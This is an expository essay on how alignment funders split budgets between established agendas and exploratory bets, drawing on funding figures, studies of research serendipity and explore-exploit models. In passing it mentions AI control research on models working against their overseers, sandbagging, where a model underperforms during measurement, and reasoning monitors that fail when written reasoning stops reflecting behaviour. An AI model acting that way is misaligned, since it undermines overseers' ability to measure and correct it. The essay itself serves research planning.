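# Building alignment research portfolios that leave room for unexpected discoveries

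## What a research portfolio is and who pays for alignment research

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. The definition in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, a grant announcement from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also covers avoiding harmful side effects and keeping AI under human oversight. A small present-day example is training a chatbot to admit that it doesn't know an answer when a confident guess would please the user more. Nobody knows which approach will work for much more capable systems, so funders usually back several at once.

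Suppose a foundation has $20 million to give this year. Four teams it already supports have done good work and want bigger grants, and together they could use the whole sum. The foundation has also received a few unusual proposals. Two economists want to apply the theory of incentives to AI systems, a physicist has an idea about training, and a graduate student wants six months to investigate something strange they saw a model do. If the foundation compares the proposals head to head, the established teams will probably win every time because they have results to show. The foundation then funds none of the unusual projects, even though nobody there decided to exclude them.

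A research portfolio is the set of projects that a funder or lab supports at one time, judged as a whole. Ten projects on the inner workings of one kind of language model make a different portfolio from five such projects plus five on other questions, even if reviewers rated all the projects equally.

### The other basic terms

Each of the four established teams has a focused agenda, meaning a sustained programme of work on one approach with stated goals and a committed team. Redwood Research, a nonprofit lab, has an agenda on AI control, the search for ways to use an AI system safely even if it is working against its overseers.

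Exploration is work on approaches whose value is still largely unknown, done partly to learn whether they are any good. The economists in the example have real counterparts in Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. They hold a grant from the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's funding programme, to study AI systems with mechanism design, the economics of rules and incentives. One of their questions is what happens when designers can choose what a system remembers and forgets. It is not yet known whether this work will help to align AI systems, and the grant is partly for finding out.

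People often confuse novelty with research risk. Novelty is how far a project departs from earlier work, and studies often measure it by unusual combinations of cited sources or topics. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford, who hold another Alignment Project grant, would presumably score high because they want to make AI training more predictable with a training procedure whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. Research risk is uncertainty about whether a project will succeed. Repeating a familiar experiment on a model a hundred times larger may be very risky but hardly novel. An anthropological study of AI developers could be novel and still almost certain to produce something useful.

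An anomaly is a result that conflicts with what the researchers expected. In a recent case, called emergent misalignment, researchers trained a language model further on one narrow task, and it began to behave badly far outside that task. Some anomalies turn out to be artefacts, which are results produced by an error or quirk of the method. The work that Thinking Machines Lab would like to fund includes finding out which such effects are robust and which are peculiar to one experimental set-up (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

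Serendipity means making a valuable discovery without looking for it, or reaching one by an unplanned route. For example, Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 while studying electrical discharges in glass tubes.

### Why alignment is a hard case

Funders of medicine and physics also have to choose between established programmes and odd ideas, and most of the evidence on how to choose comes from them. But while cancer researchers have tumours to study, the AI systems that most worry alignment researchers do not exist yet, so they work on present models and hope that the results carry over. The UK AI Security Institute warns that methods which work for today's models "may not hold up tomorrow". An agenda can therefore appear successful for years and still fail on the systems that matter. An idea with no present use may also turn out to be the one people need, which makes it hard to rank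 proposals now.

The field also has no agreed measure of progress. Researchers working to make AI more capable can track their progress with test scores. A good score on a safety test is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned only to do well on tests. For example, in its list of research questions, Thinking Machines Lab proposes training models to be better at defending computer systems than at attacking them. It notes that an apparent gap between the two skills might be real, might disappear under pressure from an attacker, or might come from sandbagging, where a model underperforms during measurement. Because such results are hard to interpret, a funder can't simply move money towards whichever agenda has the best scores.

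A portfolio also has a time horizon, the period in which results must arrive to be useful. The head of AI grantmaking at Coefficient Giving writes in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that many experts now think transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. The foundation has set up a team to plan for that case, while its other AI teams hedge across longer and shorter timelines. The author also thinks most of its work is worth doing even if transformative AI takes longer.

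A short horizon works against early bets, which tend to take years to show results. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), by its chief executive, Alexander Berger, gives an example. In 2019 the foundation gave $250,000 to some Stanford students whose side project was a summer programme for people who wanted to work on AI safety. The first full cohort of what became MATS, now a large training programme for alignment researchers, had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The example illustrates Berger's point that early bets compound, though he chose it because it succeeded, and the results took years. Berger also quotes an old remark that people underestimate what can happen in five or ten years, and wonders in a footnote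 how true it will remain as AI speeds up.

### Who pays

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems have their own alignment teams, and the cost of those teams is the largest gap in accounts of alignment funding. Wojciech Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, an essay for the OpenAI Foundation, writes that AI companies are investing "substantial resources" in model safety but gives no figure. Without such figures, one funder's share can be stated only for research outside the labs. Even that total is uncertain. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a careers guide from 80,000 Hours, says it is hard to know exactly how much philanthropic money has gone into the field.

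The labs also fund outside researchers. THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026) describes OpenAI's new fellowship alongside research programmes at Google and academic grants from Microsoft and Meta, not all of them specifically about alignment. Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service. OpenAI says such spending is worthwhile because labs have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful inquiry, and independent teams can pursue ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organization's roadmap".

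Outside the labs, the largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from one partner, Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Probably few people planned for this increase. As late as March, Coefficient Giving warned in its letter that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026.

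These sums include computer security and fieldbuilding, such as training programmes, as well as research. For technical AI safety alone, the foundation gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. Some commitments also cover more than one year, such as Redwood Research's latest award of more than $70 million, which runs over two years.

Government programmes are much smaller. The British government's Alignment Project started in July 2025 with just over £15 million and has since grown to £27 million (about $36 million), roughly a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed in that one August. Its first round supports 60 projects, chosen from more than 800 applications. Grants typically run from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the programme's page for applicants, *The Alignment Project*, which lists widening the range of ideas and approaches as an aim.

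It is only partly a government programme, though. The backers listed on the UK AI Security Institute's site include Canadian and Australian public bodies, but also OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, and several smaller funds, such as Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

### What one very large funder means for variety

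When funding is this uneven, one organisation's habits can shape what the rest of the field works on. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, from 2025, offered about $40 million over five months for work on a list of research areas that its staff drew up with technical advisers. The call was open to people who had barely thought about those topics, and Berger credits it with helping to more than triple the foundation's technical safety giving. A researcher who needs a grant and knows of one large source has good reason to write a proposal that fits the list, so work on other topics can become scarce even if nobody forbids it.

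A shortage of staff time can also affect which ideas get funded. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving when it was still called Open Philanthropy, agreed with a critic that having too few grantmakers had held back its technical safety giving, though he added that the team had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for money. In 2026 Coefficient Giving still named staff time as the main limit on scaling its impact. Renewing a grant to a team the staff know well probably takes less time than evaluating an unfamiliar idea from a stranger, so the shortage likely affects unfamiliar ideas most. There are exceptions, such as the $10 million that Coefficient Giving approved, 12 days after the first conversation, for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. But its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, has a Fields Medal, so he was not an unknown applicant.

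One large foundation that deliberately spreads its money could well hold a more varied portfolio than a dozen small ones that follow the same fashion. Berger writes that the foundation has no "single theory of change" for AI, and he warns against funders who think they have all the answers and treat grantees almost as subcontractors. But a single foundation can't supply a second opinion. If its staff share a mistaken assumption, many of its grants may be correlated bets, meaning projects that tend to fail together because they rest on the same assumption. For example, ten methods for monitoring an AI system by reading its written reasoning would all fail if that reasoning stopped reflecting what the system does. An applicant whom the foundation turns down also has few other places to ask for several million dollars.

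### The money that may be coming

Other large donors may soon change this. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Alina Maria Stan, 2026) reports Berger's projection that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. If 1% of that went to alignment, the field would gain $400 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving's broader total for 2025.

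Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company's valuation reached $1.5 trillion, its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, and the company itself has pledged 5% of its shares. Employees who hold stock may also donate.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is slightly further along in turning shares into grants. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes The New York Times on a tax filing that valued the foundation's stake at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. The foundation awarded about $41 million that year. Its grantmaking has since sped up, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), which puts its commitments over the eight months to December 2026 at $1 billion,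 with several hundred million dollars already paid out.

Only part of this concerns alignment. When Zaremba wrote, the foundation was completing more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. The safety of AI models is one of four areas in that programme, along with biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation expects to put $25 billion into AI resilience and the life sciences in the coming years, but has not said how it will divide the money.

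More money would not automatically bring more independent judgement. Business Today (2026) reported that OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, and that the UK AI Security Institute will oversee the money through its existing grantmaking pipeline. In 2025, Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million across all its causes on behalf of donors other than Good Ventures. New donors without expert staff may well also hand their money to the few grantmakers who already decide most of the field's grants.

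The new money also depends heavily on how well the AI companies do. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the valuations of the companies under scrutiny. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading labs are to lose some 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and suspects that older donors such as Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn are heavily exposed too. One commenter cited an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude but would have guessed higher. Another wondered whether a crash might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be worth much less if AI stalled. The work might be less urgent then, but a team that had hired people because it was promised a grant would still struggle to pay them.

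### The order of the decisions

A funder who thinks in portfolios can start by learning how often researchers find something nobody was looking for, because the case for leaving room for unexpected discoveries depends on it. The funder can then decide what share of the budget to spend on exploration, and check whether the projects it supports really are different bets.

Funders next have to decide how far to rely on expert reviewers when a proposal is risky or novel, and whether to use other rules, such as a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove weak proposals and a random draw decides among some or all of the rest. Once a project is funded, grant terms and lab practices determine how freely a researcher can follow a surprise. Someone then has to tell an important anomaly from an error, and AI research already has successes and failures at this to learn from. The last step is to judge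 the portfolio and decide whether to end an agenda.

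## How often research finds something nobody was looking for

In 1945 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had run American wartime research, argued in *Science, The Endless Frontier* that nobody could neatly plan science or tie it to social goals. He wrote that medical progress had often come from "remote and unexpected sources" and would continue to. Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia, by contrast, wanted the government to direct research at specific social and economic needs, and to fund it on political as well as scientific grounds.

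The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, has mostly agreed with Bush. Its first head of grants argued in 1946 that the side paths of research often lead to more important findings than the main roads. Its director Harold Varmus made much the same argument in 1997, when critics in Congress complained that NIH spending did not match the diseases Americans suffer from. Patients' groups that lobby for money for one disease assume instead that the money will mostly produce advances against that disease.

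Alignment funders face a version of this choice when they decide whether to publish a list of research areas, as Open Philanthropy did in 2025, or to consider whatever researchers propose. For decades, there was little evidence to support either approach. According to the University of Sussex's *Serendipity in research and innovation*, which describes a five-year project on the question, there was little evidence of how often serendipity occurs or how much it matters.

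### Four types of serendipity

Part of the difficulty is that people use the word "serendipity" for several things. Ohid Yaqub, who leads the Sussex project, tried to separate them in *Serendipity* (2016). He spent six months in the archive of the sociologist Robert Merton, who had collected notes, letters and clippings on the subject since the 1940s. Yaqub built a database of 118 examples, dropped eight that turned out to be coincidences, and sorted the rest by whether the researchers had a particular problem in mind and what kind of problem the discovery solved.

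| Type | The search | What the discovery solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian, after Horace Walpole, who coined the word | Aimed at a problem | A different problem | In 1897 Buchner wanted to extract proteins from bacteria. He found that yeast extract without whole cells still turns sugar into alcohol, which opened up the study of enzymes. |
| Mertonian | Aimed at a problem | The same problem, by an unexpected route | In 1948 Cade tested uric acid as a treatment for mania, using a lithium salt of it. The treatment worked, but because of the lithium. |
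| Bushian | No particular problem | A problem that already existed | In 1879 Fahlberg was studying the general properties of sugar when he noticed a sweet taste on his hands. It was saccharin. |
| Stephanian, after the economist Paula Stephan | No particular problem | A problem that came up later | In 1903 Benedictus dropped a flask and the pieces held together. He later heard about car accidents and flying glass, and made safety glass. |

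Half of these types of serendipity come from research with a goal, so serendipity alone is not an argument against setting goals. Yaqub adds that if surprises are just as common in targeted research, the usual case for basic research is weaker. In support of Bush's side, he says that a few lucky finds may matter more than many ordinary ones. He traces the tangled origins of the dye and drug industries through about eight such finds, from a local fever remedy to a mouldy melon in a fruit market.

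We can't tell from the archive how often unexpected discoveries happen. People saved these stories because they ended well. Merton suspected that many were exaggerated and left himself notes to check them, but he rarely managed to. Yaqub required only that an example be plausible. The line between aimless and directed research is also blurry. Fahlberg's research looks aimless, for example, but a sugar importer was paying for it.

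Yaqub suggests that serendipity may be more common in young fields and in highly empirical ones, but he offers this as a possibility to investigate and has no measurements to support it. Alignment is young and much of it is now experimental, so unexpected findings might be more common there too.

### How far NIH papers stray from their grants

*Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024) is the largest attempt to measure how often research produces unexpected findings. Since 2008 the NIH has labelled its grants by disease, condition and area of research, currently using 293 categories. It does not label the resulting papers, so Aslan and colleagues trained a text classifier on the grants' abstracts until it could predict the NIH's labels fairly well, then ran it on the papers' abstracts.

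A category counted as unexpected if the paper had it and the grant did not. Suppose the NIH labels a grant "diabetes" and "obesity", and the classifier labels one of the resulting papers "diabetes", "obesity" and "kidney disease". The paper has one unexpected category, "kidney disease", which is a third of its categories.

The sample consisted of 90,962 grants, worth $94.1 billion, that began between 2008 and 2016. Each grant was paired with the papers that acknowledged it, which gave about 1.25 million pairs. There were only about 716,000 different papers, because a paper that acknowledged three grants appeared in three pairs. In 70% of the pairs the paper had at least one unexpected category, and on average 40% of a paper's categories were unexpected. Some NIH categories are near-duplicates, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health". When Aslan and colleagues merged similar categories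 into 32 clusters, the figures fell to 58% and 33%.

To allow for classifier errors, they randomly deleted unexpected categories at the rate at which the classifier wrongly assigns each one. They still found at least one unexpected category in 66% of pairs, or 55% with the clusters. They also had two experts classify 38 grants and papers by hand, using a separate list of diseases. The experts agreed on 18 of the 19 pairs that the automatic method had marked as unexpected, and found four that it had missed.

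These numbers also give Kilgore's side some support. Only 13% of papers, or 11% using the clusters, shared no category with their grant. Most papers departed somewhat from their grant but still contained something on the topic the NIH had paid for.

The NIH also issues targeted calls, which set money aside for a narrowly defined area. Papers from these calls were about 4 percentage points more likely to have an unexpected category than papers from ordinary grants, for which researchers propose their own topics. The difference was about 3 points once Aslan and colleagues allowed for the type of grant. One would expect the targeted calls to produce fewer surprises, not more. Grants focused on a disease had a share of unexpected categories 3 to 4 points lower than other grants, as Bush would have predicted, though all these differences are small.

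They are also only correlations. NIH staff sometimes use targeted calls to support work that ordinary peer review would penalise, so the calls may attract unusual projects. They may also attract different people. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated that it takes a lot of money to get a scientist to change topic even slightly, but that targeted grants may more than offset this cost by attracting more productive scientists. Still, the NIH data don't support the fear that a targeted call stops researchers from finding anything outside its target.

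### What topic labels miss

The Aslan figures measure spillover, the movement of results from one topic into another, which is not quite the same as surprise. Aslan and colleagues acknowledge that a category missing from the grant's abstract may not have surprised the people doing the work.

Results can also look unexpected because applicants tailored their proposals to win funding. In 2014 Bhaven Sampat, later one of Aslan's co-authors, compared NIH grants with their results and found that 50–60% of publications fell outside the main disease area of the institute that funded them. Nearly half of the drugs he studied also traced back to a grant in a different disease area. Reviewing the study for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, Mark McKenna pointed out that some applicants may have written their proposals for a particular institute because it had money, while planning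 the seemingly serendipitous results all along. McKenna doubted that planning explained all of the spillover, and that seems right, but nobody knows how much it explains. Proposals written to fit a large alignment funder's list would make it similarly hard to measure how many findings were unexpected.

Topic labels also miss surprises that stay within a topic. Cade's lithium result would probably count as fully expected, because he set out to treat mania and found a treatment for it. Topic labels also don't measure a result's value. When Aslan and colleagues looked only at the most highly cited papers, down to the top 1%, their main figures changed by at most 1.4%. Citations are a crude measure, but if straying from the topic were a good way to find important results, one might expect it to be more common among those papers.

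Spillover also varies between diseases. In *Cross-disease spillover from research funding*, Coburn, Yaqub and colleagues mapped 337,573 publications from grants for four diseases and found that the frequency and direction of spillover differed among them. An average for all of medicine is therefore a poor guide to any one disease. It is an even worse guide to alignment, where the topics are fewer and overlap heavily. Because one alignment paper might reasonably belong under four headings, even a 70% spillover rate could mean very little.

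The NIH papers came out an average of 3.4 years after the grant started, and later papers were more likely to have unexpected categories. A funder who looked only at work that had appeared by the end of a two-year grant, such as Redwood Research's, would probably find a smaller share of it unexpected than the NIH figures suggest.

### What scientists themselves report

Another way to find out what researchers expected is to ask them. *Knowledge Creation Process in Science* (Nagaoka, Igami and colleagues, 2011) surveyed about 2,100 scientists in Japan and 2,300 in the United States, each about one paper from the early 2000s. About a third of the papers were in the most highly cited 1% of their field, and the rest were selected at random. Roughly a quarter of the scientists contacted replied.

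Few projects went entirely to plan. Among the highly cited papers, only 11% in Japan and 14% in the US came from projects that followed the original plan and produced a main result about as significant as the researchers had expected. For ordinary papers the figure was 17% in both countries. But complete changes of course were rare even among the highly cited papers, with only 6% in Japan and 7% in the US coming from projects that turned out "quite different" from the plan.

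Nagaoka and colleagues also asked scientists whether their research had answered questions they had not originally posed. In the US, 42% said yes for ordinary papers and 49% for highly cited ones. The Japanese figures were 65% and 75%, but they include surprises in secondary results, while the US figures cover only the main result. In a follow-up survey that used the stricter definition, the Japanese rate was about 40%.

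Computer science and mathematics had the highest rates of any American field, at 58% for ordinary papers and 67% for highly cited ones. It is the surveyed field closest to alignment research, although these papers are about twenty years old and most have nothing to do with AI safety.

The survey covers only published papers, so if a team spent a year following up a strange result and published nothing from it, it would miss that year. Scientists reported more serendipity in projects that departed from their plans, but a funder can't work out from this how likely a detour is to lead to a discovery. Scientists may also remember a project as more surprising than it was.

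In *Management of science, serendipity, and research performance*, Murayama, Nirei and Shimizu (2015) used the same survey to ask whether serendipity leads to better research, and concluded that on average it does. The earlier working paper makes this conclusion look less secure. In it, Murayama and colleagues wrote that about 55% of scientists reported serendipity, which is roughly the result of pooling the American answers with the looser Japanese ones. They also found no clear link between serendipity and citations in a simple regression that allowed for funding, team size and track record.

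They argued that the simple regression was misleading because researchers pursue a surprise only if it already looks valuable. So they used instrumental variables, a method that uses only the part of serendipity that some outside factor predicts. Their outside factors were whether contact with visiting researchers, and with people who had different skills, had been important in conceiving the project. The link then became positive. Taken literally, the estimate means that a serendipitous paper would get about four times as many citations, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 to 14 times. But the method assumes that such contact raises citations only by producing serendipity, which is hard to believe because these conversations could improve a paper in many other ways.

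Murayama and colleagues also found that serendipity was more common where a leading scientist also managed the project, though this advantage shrank as projects grew. Larger projects published more papers when different people managed and led the research. Murayama and colleagues think a scientist in charge can change the plan without first persuading a manager. That would apply to alignment teams as much as to any others, but this finding is also a correlation.

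### Who benefits from a chance encounter

A funder might hope to produce more surprises by exposing researchers to unfamiliar ideas. *Serendipity in Science* (Nahm, Murciano-Goroff and colleagues, 2023) tested this using a change in how libraries shelved journals. In the 1980s, scientists looked for papers on library shelves, where journals stood in alphabetical order. Libraries filed most journals by title but some under the organisation that published them, so the *Journal of the American Medical Association* stood under A. New cataloguing rules then moved it to J and changed the places of about 600 other journals. A doctor fetching it would now pass different journals on the way, for reasons unrelated to medicine.

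Nahm and colleagues studied 2.4 million papers by about 520,000 scientists at 115 North American universities. After a journal moved, scientists who had used it became less likely to cite its old neighbours and more likely to cite its new ones. The chance that a scientist cited an unfamiliar journal in a given year rose by 1 to 5 percentage points, from a base of about 69%.

They then looked at whether the work itself became more innovative. They counted a paper as destabilising if later researchers cited it without the older work it drew on, and as consolidating if they cited both. On average, the reshelving made no discernible difference.

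The effect varied between scientists. Nahm and colleagues called scientists open if many of their past citations were to work outside their main field. After the reshelving, the most open scientists were 8% more likely than the least open to publish a destabilising paper. Scientists who had published mostly in one field showed no such gain. They became slightly less likely to cite unfamiliar journals and relied more on familiar ones, perhaps because their usual journals had become harder to find.

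This result has limitations. Nahm and colleagues could find the exact year of the change for only 49 of the 115 universities and assumed 1981 for the others, though the results held when they used the 49 alone. Most libraries switched at about the same time, so the effect of the shelves could be confused with anything else that affected broad and narrow scientists differently in the early 1980s. The measure of innovation may also be misleading here. Scientists who start citing distant journals will have references that colleagues in their field are unlikely to repeat, and this alone could make their papers look more destabilising.

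If the finding is right, mixing people and ideas at random will do little for most researchers, and the benefit will go to those who already read widely. This matters for the popular idea of bringing outsiders into alignment. An economist who has spent twenty years on one branch of economics is new to alignment but, by this measure, not at all open. Such a person may still be well worth funding, but for their expertise rather than in the hope of unexpected discoveries.

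### What a funder can infer

Research commonly ends up partly outside what its proposal described, so an alignment funder should not treat a grantee's change of question as a sign that something has gone wrong. This applies to focused agendas as much as to open-ended grants, since the NIH's targeted calls produced at least as much spillover as its other grants.

The spillover studies and the survey don't show that funders should stop setting goals. That would require comparing the discoveries per dollar from directed and undirected funding, including projects that discover nothing, and neither source allows this comparison. A high rate of unexpected findings could even be a reason to set goals, if the same grant can produce both those findings and the intended results.

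Two differences between medicine and alignment also make the average unexpected finding worth less to an alignment funder. First, a cancer grant that produces a finding about diabetes still benefits diabetics, but an alignment grant that drifts from its topic may make AI more capable and no safer. Second, an alignment funder may have less time to wait for a finding to become useful. After Hans Christian Ørsted noticed in 1820 that an electric current moved a compass needle, about a decade passed before others turned this into electromagnetic induction and the telegraph. A funder who expects transformative AI within a few years should put a low value on findings that would take that long to find a use. That funder has more reason to look for Mertonian discoveries, in which a team already working on an alignment problem solves it by a route nobody had planned.

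## Deciding what share of the budget goes to exploration

A funder that compares unusual proposals with established teams one by one will probably fund only the established teams. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) explains why. Exploration, such as search and experimentation, competes for money and people with exploitation, which means refining and using what an organisation already knows how to do. An organisation that only explores collects undeveloped ideas and never gets very good at anything, while one that only exploits can get stuck with a mediocre method because it never tries a better one.

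March thought exploration usually loses out to exploitation because its returns are less certain, arrive later and often benefit some other part of the organisation. A team also gets better at a method by using it, so the method compares better with the alternatives and the team uses it more. An inferior method can win simply because people have had more practice with it. In alignment, the closest equivalent to exploitation is funding a focused agenda.

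March also simulated an organisation whose 50 members held beliefs about 30 features of the world. Members gradually adopted the organisation's official beliefs, which in turn moved towards those of the best-informed members. The organisation ended up knowing most when it learned quickly from its members and they adopted its views slowly, because members who conformed quickly had nothing left to teach it. A field that trains newcomers rapidly in its existing opinions might likewise learn less from them. But the organisation in March's model can always tell which members are better informed than it is, and alignment funders often can't.

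March showed why exploration tends to get too few resources, but he gave no formula for the right amount. Mathematicians and economists have found exact answers for some simple versions of the problem.

### Slot machines and closed boxes

The best-known version is the bandit problem, named after the slot machines called "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces a row of machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. With each pull, the gambler may win money and also learns something about that machine. The gambler must decide whether to stay with the machine that has paid best so far or try one that might be better.

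The British mathematician John Gittins found that in one version of this problem, where later winnings count for less than earlier ones, the gambler can give each machine a score and always play the machine with the highest. *Gittins Allocation Indices* explains that this score, now called the Gittins index, combines the payoff the gambler expects from a machine with the value of what they would learn from another pull. So if two machines have paid out equally often, the one the gambler has tried less tends to score higher.

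Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, describe the basic idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. In their example, you already have a prize worth 10 and can open either of two boxes, or both in turn, for a fee of 1 each. At the end you keep only the best prize. The first box has a 50% chance of holding 14, the second has a 20% chance of holding 18, and each is otherwise empty.

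A box's index is the size of prize in hand at which opening the box just breaks even. The first box's index is 12, because if you already have 12, an even chance of gaining 2 more is worth exactly the fee of 1. The second box's index is 13, because a one-in-five chance of gaining 5 more is also worth 1. It is therefore better to open the second box first, even though its average prize is only 3.6 and the first box's is 7. This order gives an expected 11.4 after fees, compared with 11.3 for starting with the first box.

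In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), the economist Martin Weitzman proved that this rule is the best one for boxes and applied it to industrial research. In his example, a company wants a cheaper way to make a product. It can develop one or both of two technologies but will use at most one. Alpha costs 15, takes one period to develop, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. Interest is 10% per period.

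If the company could develop only one of them, alpha would be worth 55.5 and omega 19.7. But if it can try them in turn, it should start with omega, because that plan is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. If omega succeeds, the company doesn't have to pay for alpha, and if omega fails, alpha is still available. The order depends on the chance of a result good enough to end the search, not on how bad a disappointing result would be. Weitzman concluded that unlikely projects with high payoffs should be prime candidates for early investigation.

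The advantage in Weitzman's example is under 1%, and it depends on assumptions he called unrealistic. A binding deadline shifts the best plan towards safer projects. If projects yield benefits while the search continues, it may be right to start with a cheap, safe one. Both points matter in alignment, where time may be short and a method that makes today's models safer is useful immediately. Weitzman also had no simple rule for running several projects at once, as a research portfolio does, or for projects whose results are informative about each other.

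He still thought something like his rule would belong in any good strategy, and Scully and Terenin report that the index often performs well in problems where nobody can prove it is best. The larger problem for alignment funders is that these rules assume they know the odds and can recognise a valuable result when they see it.

### How long a trial takes to pay for itself

A made-up example can illustrate the effect of a deadline. Suppose an established agenda yields 10 units of useful progress a year, while a new approach has a 10% chance of yielding 40 units a year and otherwise yields nothing. A one-year trial that uses the whole budget will show whether the new approach works.

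During the trial year the funder gets 4 units on average, which is 10% of 40. After that, the funder has a 10% chance of getting 40 a year and a 90% chance of going back to the established agenda and getting 10, so the average is 13. If the research has T years in which to be useful, the two plans yield:

- new approach first: 4 + 13(T − 1)
- established agenda throughout: 10T

The trial produces a net gain only if T is more than 3. It loses 6 units in the first year and gains 3 in each later year, so the funder needs two more years to break even.

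If the trial takes three months, it gives up only 1.5 units and breaks even after nine months. With these yields and odds, the break-even time is always three times the length of the trial. Exploration is therefore easier to justify when the time horizon is long and experiments are fast. If AI progress halved both the time left and the length of an experiment, the answer would stay the same.

Nobody knows T, but a funder might give an 80% chance that only two years remain and a 20% chance that ten do. The trial loses 3 units in the first case and gains 21 in the second, for an average gain of 1.8. So a funder who thinks transformative AI will probably arrive in two years can still have good reason to run a one-year trial, even though it will probably be a waste. Planning around the most likely date is a mistake here, because most of the gain comes from the longer timelines.

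Using the whole budget for a trial also makes the loss unusually large. If a tenth of the money is enough to find out whether the new approach works, the rest can stay with the established agenda. The loss in the trial year is then 0.6 units instead of 6, and the break-even time falls from three years to about 14 months. This is probably the best argument for small exploratory grants when time is short, as long as a small grant is enough to settle the question.

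### Why the answer is usually a share

In the first version of the example, the funder should put either everything or nothing into the new approach, because every dollar spent on the same work yields as much as the last. In real research, a well-funded team has usually hired the best available people and started on its best ideas, so the next million dollars buys less.

Returns are often described as logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the money adds the same amount of progress. An extra dollar then does half as much good for a team with twice the budget. The funder should keep moving money until the last dollar does the same amount of good in both places. Coefficient Giving describes its traditional approach to dividing money between causes in much the same way.

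Suppose the funder spends x on the established agenda and y on the new approach. If returns are logarithmic and weighted by the average yearly yields, the last dollar is worth 10/x on the established agenda and 4/y on the new approach. These are equal when y is 40% of x, which gives the new approach 4/14 of the budget, or 29%. For a foundation with $20 million, that is about $5.7 million. The funder would spend this much even if it learned nothing from the trial.

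Counting the value of what the trial teaches raises the new approach's share of the budget. If five years remain, knowing the result is worth an average of 3 units in each of the four years after the trial, or 12 in total. Adding these to the original 4 gives the new approach a weight of 16 against 10, and so 62% of the budget during the trial year. The share is 50% if three years remain and 41% if two remain. With logarithmic returns, the right share changes gradually with the time remaining, rather than jumping from nothing to everything at three years as it did with constant returns.

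This calculation is rough because it uses the value of learning from the all-or-nothing version and assumes that learning also has logarithmic returns. The percentages are higher than most funders would need, because the calculation compares one new approach with only one established agenda. With four equally good established agendas, the new approach would get 29% in the five-year case. If the trial fails, the funder stops after spending 62% of one year's money, which is about 12% of a five-year budget.

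Assuming logarithmic returns also guarantees that every project gets some funding, because the first dollar is always extremely valuable. People who favour large, concentrated grants have good reasons to doubt that the first dollar is worth so much.

### The case for concentration

The biggest example of concentrated alignment funding so far is Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It is the foundation's largest AI safety grant ever, and slightly more than all its 2025 technical AI safety grants combined. According to Resolution, $108 million is a base amount, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. The grant process took six weeks from the first conversation.

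Resolution argues that AI companies are building dangerous systems quickly, with large budgets and tight feedback loops, while much of the rigorous work on alignment happens at academic speed or in small nonprofits. It wants to bring a critical mass of excellent researchers from related areas into close contact and give them plenty of computing power. On this view, twenty scattered grants can't replace one such team, because a theorist with half a proof may never meet the engineer who could test it.

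If that is right, returns rise before they diminish. Suppose a new team needs $8 million before it can do anything useful. The foundation would mostly waste the $5.7 million from the earlier calculation, so it should give the team at least $8 million or nothing. How often this happens is an empirical question. A research group that depends on expensive computing clearly needs a minimum budget, while a graduate student who wants six months to investigate a strange result does not.

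The other main reason is time. Coefficient Giving's head of AI grantmaking points out that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. If many new donors do arrive, organisations that have already grown will be better able to use the donations. The foundation therefore wants to "bet big from the start" when it has high conviction, and it expects to turn down many proposals, including good ones, to protect its most important bets. Large grants also save staff time. The Resolution money would pay for 640 grants of $250,000, but staff would have to find and assess all 640 projects.

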